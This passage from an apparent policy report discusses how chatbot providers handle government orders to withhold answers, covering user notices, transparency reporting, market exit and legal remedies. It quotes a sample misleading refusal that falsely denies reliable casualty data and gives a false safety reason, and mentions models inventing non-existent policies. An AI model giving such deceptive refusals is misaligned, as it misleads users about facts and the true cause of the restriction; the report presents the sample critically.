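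The provider can also ask officials to change the order, seek help from a human rights body or sue. The Global Network Initiative accepts that companies can't sensibly challenge every demand, and suggests they weigh the likely benefit, the chance of success, the severity of the case and the cost. Losing can be expensive. In 2023 an Indian court dismissed Twitter's challenge to a series of blocking orders and told the company to pay 5 million rupees. Officials can then cite the judgment against smaller companies. A win may also come too late for people who needed to know the death toll in the week after the collapse.

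If the provider has to comply, it should limit the refusal to the country whose government demanded it. This requires handling data about users' locations, and the provider will sometimes get a location wrong. A working country filter also makes the next demand easier to obey, and other governments may notice that the company has one.

The developer should keep the refusal out of the weights that its other products share. This may be impossible for a model that needs approval in China, where the standard requires tests of the model's raw output. The developer could train a separate version for that market, but would then have to pay for and test two models. Its next model may still learn the refusal by accident if the developer trains it on conversations from the filtered service.

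Businesses that build on a model need to know about any restriction a state has imposed on it. The Oversight Board recommends that developers tell business and government customers about their safety measures in standard documents such as model cards. The Global Network Initiative wants every company in the supply chain, including suppliers of data and hardware, to document and question government demands, but leaves notifying users to the company that deploys the chatbot.

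### Telling the user

Users should get a clear, prominent and prompt notice that gives the reason for a government restriction and the authority behind it, according to the Global Network Initiative. For the dam collapse, an honest notice might read:

> We can't tell users in this country how many people died in the dam collapse. On 1 March the Communications Authority ordered us to withhold the figure under section 14 of the Emergency Information Act. Our website has the order and instructions for challenging it. The chatbot can still answer other questions about the dam.

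A misleading notice might read:

> There is no reliable information about casualties at this time. To keep you safe, I avoid speculating about sensitive events. Would you like to know how dams generate electricity?

The second notice makes a false statement, because the model has a reliable figure, and gives a false reason, because the provider acted on an order and not out of concern for the user.

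The provider's staff should write the notice and have the filter display it. If the model generates the explanation, it may cite a policy that doesn't exist, as models did in the Oversight Board's tests. The notice should appear only when the order caused the refusal. If it appears whenever the chatbot declines a question about the dam, it will wrongly attribute some of the company's own refusals to the state.

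Some laws forbid a provider from mentioning an order. The provider can then say, "We can't answer this question in your country," which tells the user that something is missing without giving a false reason. Even this may annoy a regulator who sees any notice as a protest.

The notice that the Oversight Board recommended in July 2026 would identify the country, the restriction, and whether a law, the company's own policy, a formal government request or informal government pressure had affected the answer. Companies will probably be most reluctant to disclose informal pressure, because they would be publicly accusing an official of a threat that he may deny.

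### Publishing the demand

The Oversight Board also recommends that AI companies publish two things:

- their policy on government demands that conflict with international human rights law;
- an explanation of how they responded to requests affecting the model's output, from training and fine-tuning to review before launch and changes after it.

These recommendations are not binding. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's recommendations, and the other AI companies don't even have to respond. The argument for the recommendations is still strong, because only the companies' records are likely to settle whether a government influenced an answer.

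In 2026 the main developers disclosed much more about demands for users' data than about demands to change answers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 "non-content", 146 "content" and 28 emergency requests from January to June. OpenAI uses "content requests" to mean legal process, such as a search warrant, to obtain what users typed and the answers they received. The page gives no count of demands to withhold or alter answers, so readers can't tell how many OpenAI received, if any.

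OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) includes "respecting local laws" in adapting AI to a country. In its *Model Spec*, the published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI promises further transparency when it changes that behaviour significantly because of local laws, especially where the change could affect fundamental rights. The *Model Spec* generally does not let localisation override its more important principles, but it makes an exception for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, describes account restrictions, blocked search results and appeals, but no notice for a refusal that a government requires.

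The legal requests section of Anthropic's transparency hub, updated in July 2026, likewise covers only requests for data. In its fourth report on these requests, Anthropic says it challenges requests that are too broad or vague, and notifies affected users unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. Both practices would work equally well for demands about a chatbot's answers.

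Google's *Government requests to remove content* comes closer to what the Board wants, because it counts demands from governments and courts to remove material from Google's products. But a count of removal demands is a poor measure of chatbot restrictions, because an order to make Gemini decline a question removes nothing published, and a single order could affect millions of conversations.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some further disclosure. OpenAI's report under the Act breaks down orders from member states by country and covers services including a discussion forum and the Sora video generator.

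A company can publish a demand and still comply with it. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was limiting the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request* quotes the company as saying that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default". The request concerned access to the models, not forbidden topics. In a more repressive country, publishing a demand might endanger a company's local staff, and the United Nations accepts that disclosures should not put personnel or the people affected at risk (Principle 21).

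### Staying or leaving

In 2006 Google opened a Chinese search engine that left out results the government objected to, and told users when it had done so. It argued that some access was better than none. In 2010, after a cyberattack and continuing pressure to censor, it stopped filtering and sent users to its Hong Kong site. Censorship in China continued, and most users turned to Baidu, which obeyed the censorship rules.

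The argument for staying in the country is stronger for a chatbot than it was for a search engine. Most questions have nothing to do with politics, and someone who can't ask about a massacre may still need help with a tenancy agreement or a child's illness. If the foreign provider leaves, that person may have to use a state-approved model that refuses more or repeats official statements. A provider that stays can also argue with officials about the rules.

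Critics reply that a respected company makes censorship look normal when it complies, and that its general reliability lends credibility to the answers it has changed. Demands tend to grow once a company complies, and by then it has local staff and revenue to protect. A company that is making money also has a financial reason to say it stays for its users.

The Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* asks companies to assess the short- and long-term effects of their particular product in each country, rather than telling them which countries to enter or leave. It acknowledges that even principled conduct may not improve a government's policies. Under Principle 19 of the Guiding Principles, a company that can't stop an abuse it is linked to through a business relationship should consider ending that relationship, taking into account the harm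 this might do. If it stays, it should be able to show continuing efforts to reduce the abuse and accept the consequences for its reputation.

Staying in the country is easiest to defend when the provider can refuse openly, limit the refusal to that country and answer everything else truthfully. It becomes very hard to defend if the state requires false answers or the names of people who ask forbidden questions. An open refusal leaves the user no worse informed, but a false answer misleads her, and disclosing her name could send her to prison.

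A company can also refuse to comply and let the state block it. Turkey blocked all of Wikipedia in April 2017 after the site kept articles that the government wanted removed. Turkish readers lost access for almost three years, but they knew that the state had blocked the site. Access returned in January 2020, after the Constitutional Court ruled that the block was unlawful.

### Routes for users

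A user can start by complaining to the provider. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights state that companies should have complaint procedures that people can find and trust, and should not use them to keep anyone out of court (Principles 29 and 31). The provider can't cancel a state's order, but it can confirm in writing that the order exists, which would help the user prove what caused the refusal.

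Domestic courts are the most useful route where judges are independent, because they can cancel the order. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an Indian rule that let a government unit identify online reports about the government's work as false. Under the rule, platforms that kept those reports up risked losing legal protection. One of the people who brought the case was Kunal Kamra, a comedian who uses the platforms to post political satire and was not himself regulated by the rule.

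An American user would have to rely on the First Amendment, because the United States declared when it ratified the ICCPR that people can't enforce the treaty's rights directly in American courts. She would also have to link the refusal to a particular official, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed to do. Courts in Russia and mainland China rarely overturn political censorship, and suing there can draw the authorities' attention to the user.

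If the domestic courts fail her, she may be able to complain to the Human Rights Committee, but only if the state has accepted the First Optional Protocol, a separate treaty. States can withdraw from the Protocol, as Belarus did in 2022, so she should check the UN Treaty Collection before filing to confirm that the state is still a party.

| State | Complaint to the Committee | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
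| Russia | Yes | No longer the European Court of Human Rights, for events after September 2022 |
| Turkey | Yes, with a reservation | European Court of Human Rights |
| India | No | Domestic courts |
| China | No, including for Hong Kong and Macao | Hong Kong courts, which apply a local bill of rights based on the ICCPR |
| United States | No | Domestic courts |

A user who complains to the UN Human Rights Committee must be a victim herself, give her name and normally have exhausted domestic remedies. The Committee also won't consider a complaint while another international body is examining the same matter. The Committee registered *Mavlonov* in 2004 and decided it in 2009. A chatbot will go through many versions in that time, so the user's dated transcripts may be the only remaining evidence of the refusal. If she wins, the Committee can call for a remedy but can't enforce it, as Russia's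 response to *Fedotova* showed.

A chatbot user in Turkey should consider the European Court of Human Rights instead of the UN Human Rights Committee, because the Court's judgments are legally binding, though Turkey has ignored some of them. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), the Court accepted that three law academics, including Yaman Akdeniz, were victims of a block on YouTube, because they used it actively in their work and had no equivalent. A year earlier it had rejected Akdeniz's complaint about two blocked music sites, because he was an ordinary user who could find music elsewhere. A chatbot user should therefore explain what she needed the chatbot for and why other sources wouldn't do.

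Anyone can send information to the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression about any country, including China, India and the United States, without going to court first. The Rapporteur may write to the government or the company and later publishes the letter with any reply. The Rapporteur can also comment on draft laws, so this is one of the few routes open before a rule takes effect. But the Rapporteur chooses which cases to take up, and a government can ignore the letters and comments.

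Periodic review is better suited to a pattern of refusals than to one user's complaint. The Human Rights Committee examines reports from states that are parties to the ICCPR, and campaign groups can submit their own evidence. Reviews can be many years apart; for example, the Committee examined India in 1997 and not again until 2024.

Other governments question each UN member state roughly every five years in the Universal Periodic Review, so they can ask China about chatbots even though it hasn't ratified the ICCPR. A state can decline the recommendations it receives, or even skip its review, as the United States did in November 2025.
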